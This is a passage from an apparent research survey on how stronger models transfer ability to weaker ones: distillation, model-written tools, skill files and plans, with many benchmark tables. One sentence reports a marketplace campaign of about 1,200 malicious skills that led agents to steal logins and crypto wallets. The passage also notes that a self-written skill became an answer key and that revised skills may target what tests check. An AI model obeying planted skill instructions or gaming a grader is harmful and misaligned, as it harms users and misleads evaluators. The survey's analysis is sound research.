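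Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (October 2026) studied the training process itself in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*. They ran seven pairs of models for 200 updates each. An asterisk marks a teacher made from the student by further reinforcement learning.

| Student | Teacher | Largest fall in loss | Gain in points | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, code | Qwen3 4B with RL* | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77.4% |
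| Qwen3 4B, code | Qwen3 14B | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, math | Qwen3 4B with RL | 65.1% | 22.8 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, math | Qwen3 4B | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, math | JustRL* | 96.3% | 12.0 | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, math | DeepSeek 7B with RL | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, math | DeepSeek 7B | 34.3% | 2.8 | 15.6% |

With the larger teachers, the loss stopped falling while the two models still disagreed a good deal. Zhao and colleagues describe the speed of learning with an idealized formula:

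fractional rate of decrease in loss = 2μ(1 + α)

Here μ, the strength of the learning signal, is the squared size of the gradient divided by twice the remaining loss. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training calls for. α measures whether changes in what the student writes help or hinder the update. Training can therefore stall because the signal is weak or because changes in the student's text hinder the update. In the runs studied, an estimate of μ fell about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. Changes in the student's text did not consistently explain the stalls. The study does not establish why the signal weakened, and its estimate of μ is noisy.

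The successful teachers were very close to their students, with weights that differed by 0.03% and 0.50% in overall size. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, on-policy distillation can approach any teacher that has the same architecture as the student and is close enough to it. Closeness is not the only factor, since the two larger teachers with extra reinforcement learning did better than the same-sized teachers without it. This supports Li and colleagues' point about new abilities. One of these two teachers also gave its student the largest gain in the table, although the student recovered less than half of the gap. For a developer who wants the best student, the size of the gain matters as well as the share of the gap recovered.

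Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers first did not help in this study. Two students finished at 40.2% and 22.6% with this preparation, compared with 42.7% and 22.7% without it. Both were already post-trained, whereas Li and colleagues had used a base model, so the preparation may help only when the student writes very differently from the teacher. Zhao and colleagues also used one learning rate throughout, and Xie and colleagues' results show how much the learning rate can affect a comparison.

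### A model as its own teacher

A model can also learn from an earlier version of itself. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on a mixture of company documents and chat data. This raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. The lab then trained the fine-tuned model on ordinary chat prompts, with the original model as its teacher. Instruction following recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%.

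In more ambitious forms of self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its context, such as the solution to the problem. The student attempts the problem without the solution, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. But the teacher's advantage may come entirely from the extra information. A model that has read that the answer is 42 can confidently predict "42", but the student can't learn from this how to find the answer. Yu and colleagues call this a "privilege illusion". In their experiments, giving only the teacher extra hints helped early in training, but the student's performance later declined.

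Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, tested two such methods in October 2026. One, called OPSD, had reported gains in mathematics from a teacher that saw a worked solution. But the teacher also had Qwen3's thinking mode on, while the student had it off. Adhinarta and colleagues separated the two differences. With thinking mode off, the 8-billion-weight student scored 19.3% on three competition tests before training. Its scores afterwards were:

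| What the teacher saw | Teacher's thinking mode on | Teacher's thinking mode off |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| A different problem's solution | 33.2 | 19.1 |

Showing the teacher the solution helped the student no more than showing it a solution to a different problem, and the student did best when the teacher saw no solution. The student had learned to write out its reasoning with thinking mode off. Students of thinking teachers wrote answers about three to six times as long as before, and in one setting nearly 70% of the answers contained a stray end-of-thinking marker, although the prompt had already closed the thinking block. This is an unusually clear case of elicitation, since the same model scored 63.1% before any training when its thinking mode was on.

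The other method, SDPO, gives the teacher a successful attempt from the same batch, along with error messages from failed code. Its reported gains in programming came from a test that reused the training problems with additional checks. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two sets, then trained three models on one and tested them on the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the models' scores by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points.

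## Programs that a stronger model writes for a weaker one

A stronger model can train a weaker one, or it can write a program for the weaker one to run. A generated tool is a program that a model writes and that the same model or another keeps for later use. One example is GPT-4's search function for the bookshelf puzzle.

### Making a tool

Cai and colleagues had GPT-4 make each tool in three steps. They first gave GPT-4 three solved examples of a task, and it wrote a general Python function to solve them. If the function crashed, they gave GPT-4 the error message and it tried again.

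GPT-4 then received three new examples. For each one, it wrote a short test that turned the question into a call to the function and compared the result with the known answer. If a test failed, GPT-4 could rewrite the call but not the function, and after too many failures the attempt ended. GPT-4 then packaged the function with the three tested calls, which showed the weaker model how to turn a question into a call. The weaker model read this package before every new problem and wrote one call of its own, which the computer ran.

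In the bookshelf puzzle, for example, the clue that the green book is second from the right becomes

`order.index("green") == len(order) - 2`

Python counts positions from zero, so the green book, which is fourth in a row of five, is at position 3. A student that wrote 1 instead of 2 would put the book at the far right. The function would then return white, brown, orange, gray, green without an error, because that order meets every condition it received.

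### Results with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

The table gives accuracy in percent on six tasks. The last two columns show how many of five attempts by each maker produced a function that passed its tests.

| Task | GPT-3.5, in words | GPT-3.5, with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4, in words | GPT-4 as maker | GPT-3.5 as maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 3/5 | 0/5 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 4/5 | 0/5 |
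| Closing brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Remainder problems | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 3/5 | 0/5 |

As a tool maker, GPT-3.5 failed every time on the ordering, tracking and scheduling tasks, mainly because its functions worked only for the examples it had seen. It succeeded every time on the other three tasks, so it could apparently have written its own tools for them. The gains on those three may therefore come more from running code than from GPT-4's greater ability. The tasks that GPT-3.5 failed are better evidence that something passed from the stronger model to the weaker one.

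Closing brackets, where the model has to complete a sequence such as `([{`, showed the largest of these gains after the remainder problems and scheduling. The last bracket to open must be the first to close, and a function that keeps a list of open brackets always closes them in the right order. GPT-4 scored only 87.5% with the same function, less than GPT-3.5. It sometimes closed a few brackets itself while copying the question into the call, so the function worked on the wrong sequence.

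Cai and colleagues also tried passing on GPT-4's reasoning instead of its code. GPT-3.5 read GPT-4's worked solutions as examples and then solved new problems in words. It scored 36.8% on the ordering puzzles, far below the 66.4% it reached with examples written by people. On tracking swapped objects, it scored 63.2%, about the same as with the human examples. A worked example shows GPT-3.5 which steps to take, but GPT-3.5 still has to carry out each step itself, whereas GPT-4's code carries them out when it runs.

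### What the user still has to do

GPT-3.5 got the results of GPT-4's method without learning it, so it would be no better at a related puzzle that the function doesn't cover. If two books could share a place, for example, the function would never try the right arrangement, and GPT-3.5 would have to detect that the function didn't apply.

A weaker model needs some ability of its own to use even a good tool. Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4's functions to several older OpenAI models, and the weakest, ada, scored 3.0% on the ordering puzzles. Guessing among the five answer options would have scored about 20%, so ada must usually have failed to produce a usable call. It scored 0.9% on word sorting, although the function is a single line that runs Python's built-in sort and ada only had to copy the words into a list. It did best on the remainder problems (66.0%), where a call contains just a few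 numbers.

A model with several tools also has to recognize which one fits a problem. Cai and colleagues used a separate copy of GPT-3.5 to make this choice, and it picked the right tool about 95% of the time. The test was easy because the tasks, such as sorting words and scheduling a meeting, were very different from each other.

*AgentDistill* (Qiu, Juan and colleagues, 2025) gave small models more freedom. The teacher, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, wrote programs while it solved sample problems. The researchers kept the programs from successful runs, and a strong model rewrote them in a general form and merged those that did similar jobs. The small models received the whole collection and decided whether to call a program, which one, and what inputs to give it.

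In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A single tool raised Llama 3.1 8B from 21.7% to 64.0% and GPT-3.5 from 34.3% to 82.7%. The teacher scored 99%, so the tool closed about 55% and 75% of the students' respective gaps to the teacher. Both students called the tool on every puzzle, so their remaining errors did not come from failing to call it. On questions about pathology images, the three students called a tool in 24% to 58% of cases and gained only 2.3 to 7.0 points. The teacher could add little there, since it scored 52% and one student already scored 53% without the tools. Qiu and colleagues also do not make clear whether the test questions were separate from the ones used to make the tools, so the gains may be somewhat inflated.

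Even a small model can benefit from tools that a larger one writes. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with only 350 million weights that was already good at calling tools. On ten kinds of logic and arithmetic problem, it scored 11.6% without tools and 41.5% with tools written by a model with 30 billion weights. It saw only a description of each function's name and inputs, not the code. On questions about very large tables, however, it never scored above about 4%, whichever model wrote the tools, so being good at calling tools in general was apparently not enough for that task.

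### Growing and trimming a library

A model that keeps every function it writes soon has too many to choose from. TroVE (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) builds a smaller library as it works. The same model writes and uses the functions in TroVE, but the procedure could also manage functions that a stronger model writes for a weaker one.

For each problem, the model writes five solutions that use functions from the library, five that create a new function, and five that use neither. The computer runs all fifteen and picks the most common answer. If several solutions give that answer, TroVE takes the one with the fewest operations and adds any new function in it to the library. After every 200 problems, it removes functions that the model has used fewer than

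½ × log₁₀(n)

times, where n is the number of problems so far. After 200 problems the threshold is 1.15, so a function with only one use goes. The threshold doesn't reach 2 until 10,000 problems, so on most of the datasets in the study the rule simply removes functions that the model never reused. On 5,376 problems about tables, TroVE ended with 10 functions, compared with 3,175 when the model wrote new functions for each problem without sharing them.

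Small libraries also help people check solutions. Six volunteers checked solutions to 100 table questions, taking an average of 17.5 seconds for each one that used TroVE's functions and 25.5 seconds for each one built from basic commands. They judged 87% of the TroVE solutions correctly, compared with 77% of the others.

The reported gains in accuracy have held up less well. On the MATH problems, TroVE had scored 20% and the same model without a library 12%, but TroVE had fifteen tries per problem. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the model without a library fifteen tries too, and its score rose to 24%. TroVE scored 25% after they fixed an error in how it picked its answers, and the one-point difference could be chance. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) offers a likely reason. In a repeat of the MATH experiment, the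 final libraries held only 15 functions that the model had written, and it reused two of them in correct solutions. These checked whether a number was prime and whether it was a perfect square, which the model could easily have coded again each time.

### Tools for web agents

A web agent carries out tasks on websites, usually by clicking and typing as a person would. A tool can replace a series of these actions with one call, such as searching for a product and sorting the results by price. Earlier studies disagreed about whether strong or weak models benefit more from tools. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison with five models, three frameworks and two sets of tasks. One set, WebArena, covers shopping, store administration, programming projects, a discussion forum and maps. The other, VisualWebArena, has tasks that depend on images.

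The frameworks differ mainly in where their tools come from:

- **WALT** has about 8 tools per website, apparently written by GPT-5-mini.
- **SkillWeaver** has about 88 per website, based on GPT-4o's recorded attempts at tasks.
- **Hybrid-Agent** has about 437 per website. People built these as direct interfaces to the sites' own software, so the agent can send a request without going through the page.

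The table shows how many points each model's success rate changed when it received the tools. The first number in each cell is for WebArena and the second for VisualWebArena.

| User | WALT | SkillWeaver | Hybrid-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −2.0 / −0.9 | −1.8 / −3.5 | +13.4 / +3.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.2 / +1.6 | +1.3 / −1.6 | +19.6 / +8.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | +2.1 / +0.8 | −2.4 / −3.6 | +16.5 / +4.0 |
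| Mistral Large 3.1 | +4.9 / +2.5 | −0.7 / −1.7 | +14.6 / +5.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | +4.2 / +7.1 | +2.1 / +2.0 | +12.4 / +5.5 |

Without tools, GPT-5-mini was the second-best model in WALT, behind GPT-5. The three models weaker than GPT-5-mini all gained from its tools, while GPT-5 did slightly worse with them. In SkillWeaver, GPT-4o had scored 22.6% on WebArena in earlier work, and only GPT-5-nano, at 11.0%, was clearly weaker. GPT-5-nano was also the only model that gained on both sets of tasks. Lou and colleagues conclude that model-written tools help consistently only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the model that made them.

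That is true on average, but results vary by website. SkillWeaver's tools helped GPT-5-nano overall but lowered its success rate on the shopping site from 15.5% to 10.7%. In WALT, Grok started out almost as good as GPT-5-mini, and its gains were small.

The human-built interfaces helped every model on every site, but this doesn't show that people write better tools than models do. Direct access to a site's software differs from a recorded series of clicks, and an ordinary visitor's agent may not have that access. Hybrid-Agent was also the weakest framework without tools, so it had more room to improve. GPT-5 scored 49.9% on WebArena with the human-built interfaces, less than the 52.9% it scored in WALT without tools.

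### Changing the maker

Comparing five users of the same tools doesn't show whether a stronger maker would have helped the stronger users, so Lou and colleagues had three different models write tools for the same websites. Because making tools is expensive, they did this only for the two sites where tools had made the clearest difference. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Site | Tool maker | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
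|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store administration (SkillWeaver) | No tools | 43.4 | 25.3 | 9.9 |
| | GPT-4o | 42.9 | 28.6 | 12.1 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 29.7 | 16.5 |
| | GPT-5 | 44.5 | 31.3 | 17.6 |
| Discussion forum (WALT) | No tools | 47.4 | 38.6 | 17.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 37.7 | 31.6 | 24.6 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 39.5 | 33.3 | 27.2 |
| | GPT-5 | 48.2 | 43.0 | 29.8 |

GPT-5-nano improved with tools from every model that wrote them, and it improved more when the model was stronger. GPT-5-mini improved on both sites only when GPT-5 wrote the tools. On the forum, tools from GPT-4o, a weaker model, lowered GPT-5's score by almost ten points.

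Some results don't fit the general pattern. On the store administration site, GPT-5-mini gained 3.3 points from tools written by GPT-4o, which isn't clearly stronger, and 4.4 points from its own. GPT-5 also did slightly better with its own tools on both sites, but only by one or two tasks. The experiment supports the pattern, but it doesn't show that a model can never benefit from tools written by an equal.

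More recent models seem to gain little from saving tools they write for themselves, because they can quickly write the code they need. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on office work, giving them a shell, which lets a model run any command or short program. In one version, the models could also save programs for later tasks. Adding this option changed their scores by between −2.3 and +1.3 points, well within the margin of error, and increased token use in three of four settings. The models used only 42 of their 75 saved tools in a later task.

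The model that writes the tools can nevertheless be weaker than the model that uses them, if it has learned to write good ones. Tam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-weight model to write and use tools. It wrote each tool from easy examples, and part of its reward depended on whether the tool solved harder ones. A 30-billion-weight model averaged 76.6% with the small model's tools and 70.2% with its own. That comparison doesn't include the larger model working without tools, so it shows only that the small model wrote better tools. A 350-million-weight model did about as well with tools from the trained 4-billion-weight model (42.9%) as with tools from the 30-billion-weight model, and much better than with tools the 4-billion-weight model wrote before training (23.4%).

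Testing a program in its environment can also compensate for weakness in the model that wrote it. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write code to prevent illegal moves in 145 text-based games and revise it using feedback from the games. With this code, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *ModHarness-RL* (2026), small models searched code using programs that GPT-5-mini wrote, and they did better than GPT-5-mini did without such programs. Their advantage can't have come entirely from GPT-5-mini's own skill at the task.

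### Complex tools and their costs

Lou, Peng and colleagues sorted the web tools by complexity and found that putting more of a task into one tool can make it less useful. A simple tool might open a page, a medium one might search for a product, and a complex one might search for a product and mark it as on sale. SkillWeaver had a much larger number of complex tools than the other two frameworks, and its agents never used a large share of its library in any WebArena task. Its complex tools often depended on the exact state of a page, so a small difference in the page could make one useless.

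The researchers recommend using tools for operations that work the same way every time and letting the agent make decisions that depend on the page. This seems sensible, but the evidence comes from comparing whole frameworks. SkillWeaver's tools also had trouble identifying the right button or link on a page, which would hurt even a simple tool.

Simple tools are most useful when an agent can combine them. Hybrid-Agent used at least two different tools on 52% of WebArena tasks and succeeded on 41.2% of those. For SkillWeaver the figures were 25% and 27.5%, and for WALT they were 18% and 32.1%. Harder tasks may require more tools, so these success rates don't show that using more tools causes failure.

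Tools generally increased token use in all three frameworks, most of all in Hybrid-Agent, which has hundreds of interfaces. Only WALT's agents needed fewer steps per task. The others spent time choosing tools, correcting calls and recovering from errors. Agents can avoid this overhead if code takes over more of the routine work. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) reports that reusable browser-control code cut the number of calls to the model by 76% to 92% compared with an agent that called tools one at a time. The smallest model gained the most in accuracy. Whether a tool saves more work than it took to make also depends on how often the student uses it.

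A strong model may do better with written instructions than with code. Lou, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn SkillWeaver's functions into written steps, such as opening the list of orders and finding the right one. GPT-5 did better with these instructions than with the original functions or with no help. It could skip or change a step that didn't fit the page, which it couldn't do once a function was running. GPT-5-nano did not benefit in the same way. Code may work better for a model that struggles to follow and adapt instructions.

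### Tasks that can't become code

A generated tool requires a task with rules that a program can follow, such as sorting, searching, arithmetic or a fixed series of clicks. Nobody has a set of rules for reliably telling whether a joke is funny, whether a review is sarcastic or what matters most in a long report. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists translation, summarization and sentiment analysis as tasks where tools have helped little. Any good program for these tasks would have to run a neural network, which may be no better than the model that calls it. In the paper's figures for one model with 6.7 billion weights, access to tools raised accuracy by 30.4 points in mathematics and lowered it by 0.2 points on multilingual questions.

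Many tasks combine work suited to code with work suited to textual reasoning, and a model can't always tell from the question whether code will help. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024) compared ten ways of getting models to choose between the two, and none worked reliably across 14 tasks.

One solution is to have a model handle the parts of a program that ordinary code can't. In *Chain of Code* (2023), an interpreter runs the lines it can, and the language model supplies the results of the others. To count the complaints among 200 customer reviews, for example, the model would judge whether each review is a complaint, and the code would count them. This worked well on many tasks that combine computation and judgment, but it didn't help with deciding whether a changed name was funny, which is entirely a matter of judgment. If a teacher wrote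 such a program for a weaker student, the counting would be reliable, but the student's judgment would still limit the result. Sending each review to the teacher instead might improve the result, but that part would be delegation rather than a transfer of procedural knowledge.

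## Written instructions and advice given to a weaker model

A stronger model can also write out its method for a weaker one to read. It can write instructions in advance for a type of task, or give advice while the weaker model is working on a single task. Neither changes the weaker model's weights, so the result depends on how well the weaker model follows the text.

### What a skill file contains

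A skill file is usually a small folder. The *Specification* for Agent Skills, an open format that several harnesses share, requires the folder to contain a document called SKILL.md. It begins with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025.

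Agents load a skill in stages to save room in the context. At first, the harness shows the agent only each installed skill's name and description, which take about 100 tokens per skill. If a description seems to fit the task, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only if it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for PDFs. An agent filling in a form reads the main instructions, then a separate file about forms, and can then run a script that lists the form's fields.

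*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete skill for exporting the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. The skill tells the agent to assign each shape to the nearest named group above it, convert the shape's coordinates to those of the whole scene before saving, and check for duplicate names. It also includes a script that does all this for one common file type. The agent failed every test run of this task when it had only general advice about inspecting files and checking results, but passed all five runs with the finished skill.

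A program runs the same way whichever model calls it. GPT-4's function for the bookshelf puzzle always returns the same order for the same conditions. Written instructions for the same puzzle can lead to different results with different models, because a model may not open the file, may skip a step, or may get a step wrong. But a model can also adapt instructions to a case that their author didn't foresee. A skill that includes a script leaves the mechanical steps to code and the rest to the model's judgment.

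In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a condition for stopping, and an interface for calling it. In a skill file, the short description has to convey when the skill applies, and the agent has to judge whether it does. Agents can also follow instructions they shouldn't. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace to steal login details and cryptocurrency wallets.

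### What curated skills add

SkillsBench, a test by Li and colleagues, measures how much skill files help models complete tasks. It rejects files that contain answers to a specific task. Its latest version has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and office work. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the skill files and three times without, and scored the results with fixed test programs. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

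The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6), where the models' training probably already covered more of the procedures. In one task, agents had to use US government records to identify rivers at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the standard distribution for estimating how often a river floods and gave the function calls to fit it. With it, they passed 68.5% of the time. That distribution was presumably in the training data of most of these models, so the skill may have prompted them to use something they had already learned.

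On 13 of the 87 tasks, the files lowered the average pass rate, by up to 7.4 points. Some gave a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked. Others steered the agent away from a better approach it would have taken without them, or led it to software it couldn't debug. Very long files also seemed to help little. The five tasks with the longest files gained 0.7 points on average, while the 44 with the shortest gained about 20. But the two groups contain different tasks, so length may not be the cause.

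People curated these skills from public repositories and their own professional experience. Models may have helped write some of the files, since the check for AI-written text covered only the task instructions. Li and colleagues did not compare these skills by who wrote them, so SkillsBench shows how written procedures affect an agent but not what a stronger model adds by writing them.

The average gain is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter by quality. Liu, Ji and colleagues also object, in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), that some of the skills fit their tasks too closely. For a task about counting flood days, three skills together supply the right data service, the address of the flood thresholds and code to count the days, which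 is nearly a complete solution.

### Skills that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. In one session, each agent studied a task and wrote skill files for it without solving it. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only those files. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Agent | No skills | Own skills | Curated skills |
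|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined a few runs, mostly ones with extreme results. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill files. In Claude Code, the sessions for writing the skills and solving the task shared one trial, and writing the skills sometimes used up the run before the agent produced an answer.

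When agents did read their own files, they tended to trust them. One file listed a 3D scan's units as millimeters, and the agent's figure for the object's mass was off by a factor of 1,000. The test's maintainers later accepted that reading too, so this was not clearly a mistake. The most successful file was an answer key, because its author had seen the web app that the test would grade and listed the app's faulty components by name.

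These findings don't fully explain the results. An unread file can't raise a score, but it shouldn't lower one by 11 points either. Codex and Gemini CLI wrote their files beforehand, so writing them didn't take time away from the task. The experiment is good evidence that this way of producing skills works badly, but weaker evidence that the models couldn't write a useful procedure.

In October 2026, Tao and colleagues found a smaller drop. They ran GPT-6 Luna in Codex on 83 SkillsBench tasks, and it passed 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with skills it had written for itself and 56.4% with the curated ones. It passed 60.7% with skills it had repeatedly tested and revised.

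In their method, an agent runs training tasks with the current skill file and reads the record of what went wrong. It writes one or two new versions, each with a prediction of what the change will fix, tests them, and sends them to a separate reviewer that hasn't seen its reasoning. It can try up to four versions of each skill. The instructions for this process are also a skill, which the agent had earlier improved in the same way. Without that earlier improvement, the pass rate was 55.9%, about the same as with the human skills.

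The comparison favors the revised skills because the reviser could read the tests and reference solutions for its training tasks, so some of what it wrote may concern what the tests check. The human-written skills still did better in several fields, such as cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%) and natural science (67.1% against 57.1%). The revised skills did far better in mathematics (92.0% against 40.0%), but that field had only five tasks.

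Even so, the result suggests that self-written skills may fail for lack of feedback. The same model wrote, revised and used these files, so the improvement came from feedback rather than a stronger author. A model that writes a procedure without testing it cannot discover that the coordinates are wrong or that the file will go unopened.

### Whether weaker models gain most

In SkillsBench, models with middling pass rates gained the most from written skills. This only partly supports the idea that a written procedure helps weak models more than strong ones, which may already know what to do. Fifteen of the 18 combinations of model and harness use OpenHands, which makes them easier to compare. Among these, the three models that passed less than 25% of the time without skills gained 13.2 points on average, the eight that started between 25% and 35% gained 19.3, and the four that started above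 40% gained 10.6. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, started at 16.0% and gained only 4.1 points, the least of all.

A larger evaluation in June 2026 found bigger relative gains for smaller models. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, took about 500 public skills, generated about 1,000 tasks from their contents, and tested 19 models with and without the relevant skill. These are some of the overall scores out of 100, with gains calculated before rounding:

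| Model | Without skill | With skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.6 | 92.7 | 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4 | 91.5 | 22.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.4 | 84.1 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2 | 88.2 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.7 | 84.5 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 63.0 | 81.9 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.1 | 86.6 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.4 | 83.9 | 16.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 48.2 | 56.4 | 8.2 |
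| Nemotron 3 Nano | 32.1 | 37.6 | 5.5 |

The smaller OpenAI and Anthropic models gained more than the largest ones. In the DeepSeek and Nemotron families, the smaller model gained less, and the weakest model in the study again gained the least.

Much of the gain in this study comes from the way it scores answers. Half of the rubrics check whether the agent followed the skill's preferences, such as using a new command name instead of an outdated one. An agent without the skill often can't know these preferences. Opus 4.8's score on those rubrics rose from 59.8 to 88.0, but its score for completing the task rose only from 93.3 to 97.5. On task completion alone, GPT-5.4 nano gained 8.1 points, GPT-5.4 gained 4.5, and Nemotron 3 Super gained nothing. The judge was Sonnet 4.6, which also had the largest gain. The researchers work for Tessl, the company that runs the registry where they found the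 skills.

The two studies suggest that a model gains most when it doesn't already know the procedure but is capable of carrying it out. That would also fit the tool experiments, in which OpenAI's weakest model could not copy a list of words into a sorting function.

### Finding the right skill among thousands

An agent can benefit from a skill only if it finds and opens the skill. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues made finding and opening skills progressively harder on 84 SkillsBench tasks, using a collection of 34,198 public skills. The table gives pass rates in percent.

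| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Curated, agent decides what to load | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches the collection plus the curated skills | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches the collection alone | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Claude lost more than four points from having to choose which skill files to load. It opened all the curated skills in only 49% of runs. When the researchers added irrelevant skills to bring the total to five, that share fell to 31% and the pass rate to 43.5%. Loading a skill isn't enough, though. Kimi opened at least one in 86% of runs, compared with Claude's 62%, but telling it to load them all did not improve its score.

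Search causes further losses. A single query based on the task description found 47.0% of a task's curated skills among the top five results. When Claude could rephrase its queries and inspect the results, it found 65.5%.

When the collection had no curated skills, Claude kept 3 points of its original 20-point gain, and the other two models did slightly worse than with no skills at all. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills are more likely to mislead weaker models. That is plausible, but the drops were only 2.0 and 0.8 points, or about five and two runs out of 252, so it is safer to conclude that the weaker models gained nothing. Claude could also try a task first and then rewrite the skills it had found to suit that task. This raised its score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills, but did not help when they were missing.

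### Plans from a stronger model

A plan is written for a single task, so its author can look at the actual problem, whereas a skill file has to cover a whole class of tasks. In *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote a guideline of one or two sentences for each problem in MATH-500, and another used it to solve the problem. The models are old, but the design is clear because every model served in both roles. The figures are accuracy in percent.

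| Source of the plan | Llama 1B solves | Llama 3B solves | GPT-4o-mini solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 25.2 | 42.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama 1B | 23.2 | 32.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3B | 26.0 | 37.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.4 | 53.0 | 76.2 |

GPT-4o-mini's plans closed 33% of the gap for Llama 3B and 23% for Llama 1B. Plans from a weaker model lowered the stronger solver's score each time. The smallest model's score rose to 30.2% when it wrote a simpler plan that stated only the problem's goal, instead of how to solve it.

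Some of this is delegation, since the planner does part of the solver's work. In one problem, someone has seven bags of x coins each, finds another bag with 53 coins, and can then share out all the coins, more than 200 of them, equally among eight bags. In its guideline, the planner pointed out that 7x + 53 must be divisible by 8 and greater than 200, two conditions the solver had missed when it worked alone. The solver still had to do the algebra, but the planner had already turned the story into mathematics.

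With newer models, a cheap model that follows an expensive model's plans can match the expensive model working alone. According to *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B scored 80.6% on olympiad problems when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the plans. Opus scored 80.2% when it both wrote the plans and solved the problems, at about five times the cost.

Studies disagree about whether the planner or the executor, the model that carries out the plan, needs to be stronger. In *PEAR* (2025), a weak planner hurt performance more than a weak executor. With Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles, the system scored about 30%. A somewhat stronger executor hardly helped, but replacing only the planner with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the score to about 50%. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, however, reports that the executor matters more on tasks that rely heavily on tools. On medical-record tasks, Opus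 4.6 as executor scored between 86.7% and 93.3% whichever model planned. This may be because a very capable executor can detect when a plan isn't working and depart from it.

### Advice at chosen moments

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger model advise a weaker one partway through a task, rather than give it a plan at the start, before anyone knows what will go wrong. The adviser reads the task and the record so far and replies with an assessment and suggested next steps, but the weaker model still does all the work.

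The difficulty is knowing when to ask. Models are poor at noticing their own mistakes, so Sowietzki and colleagues gave the decision to a separate controller. It can call the adviser before a step, when progress stalls, or just before the final answer, up to four times per task. It distinguishes 24 situations, according to how far the work has got (four stages), whether the latest output contains an error, no error or nothing yet, and whether the adviser has already spoken. In training, each run earns

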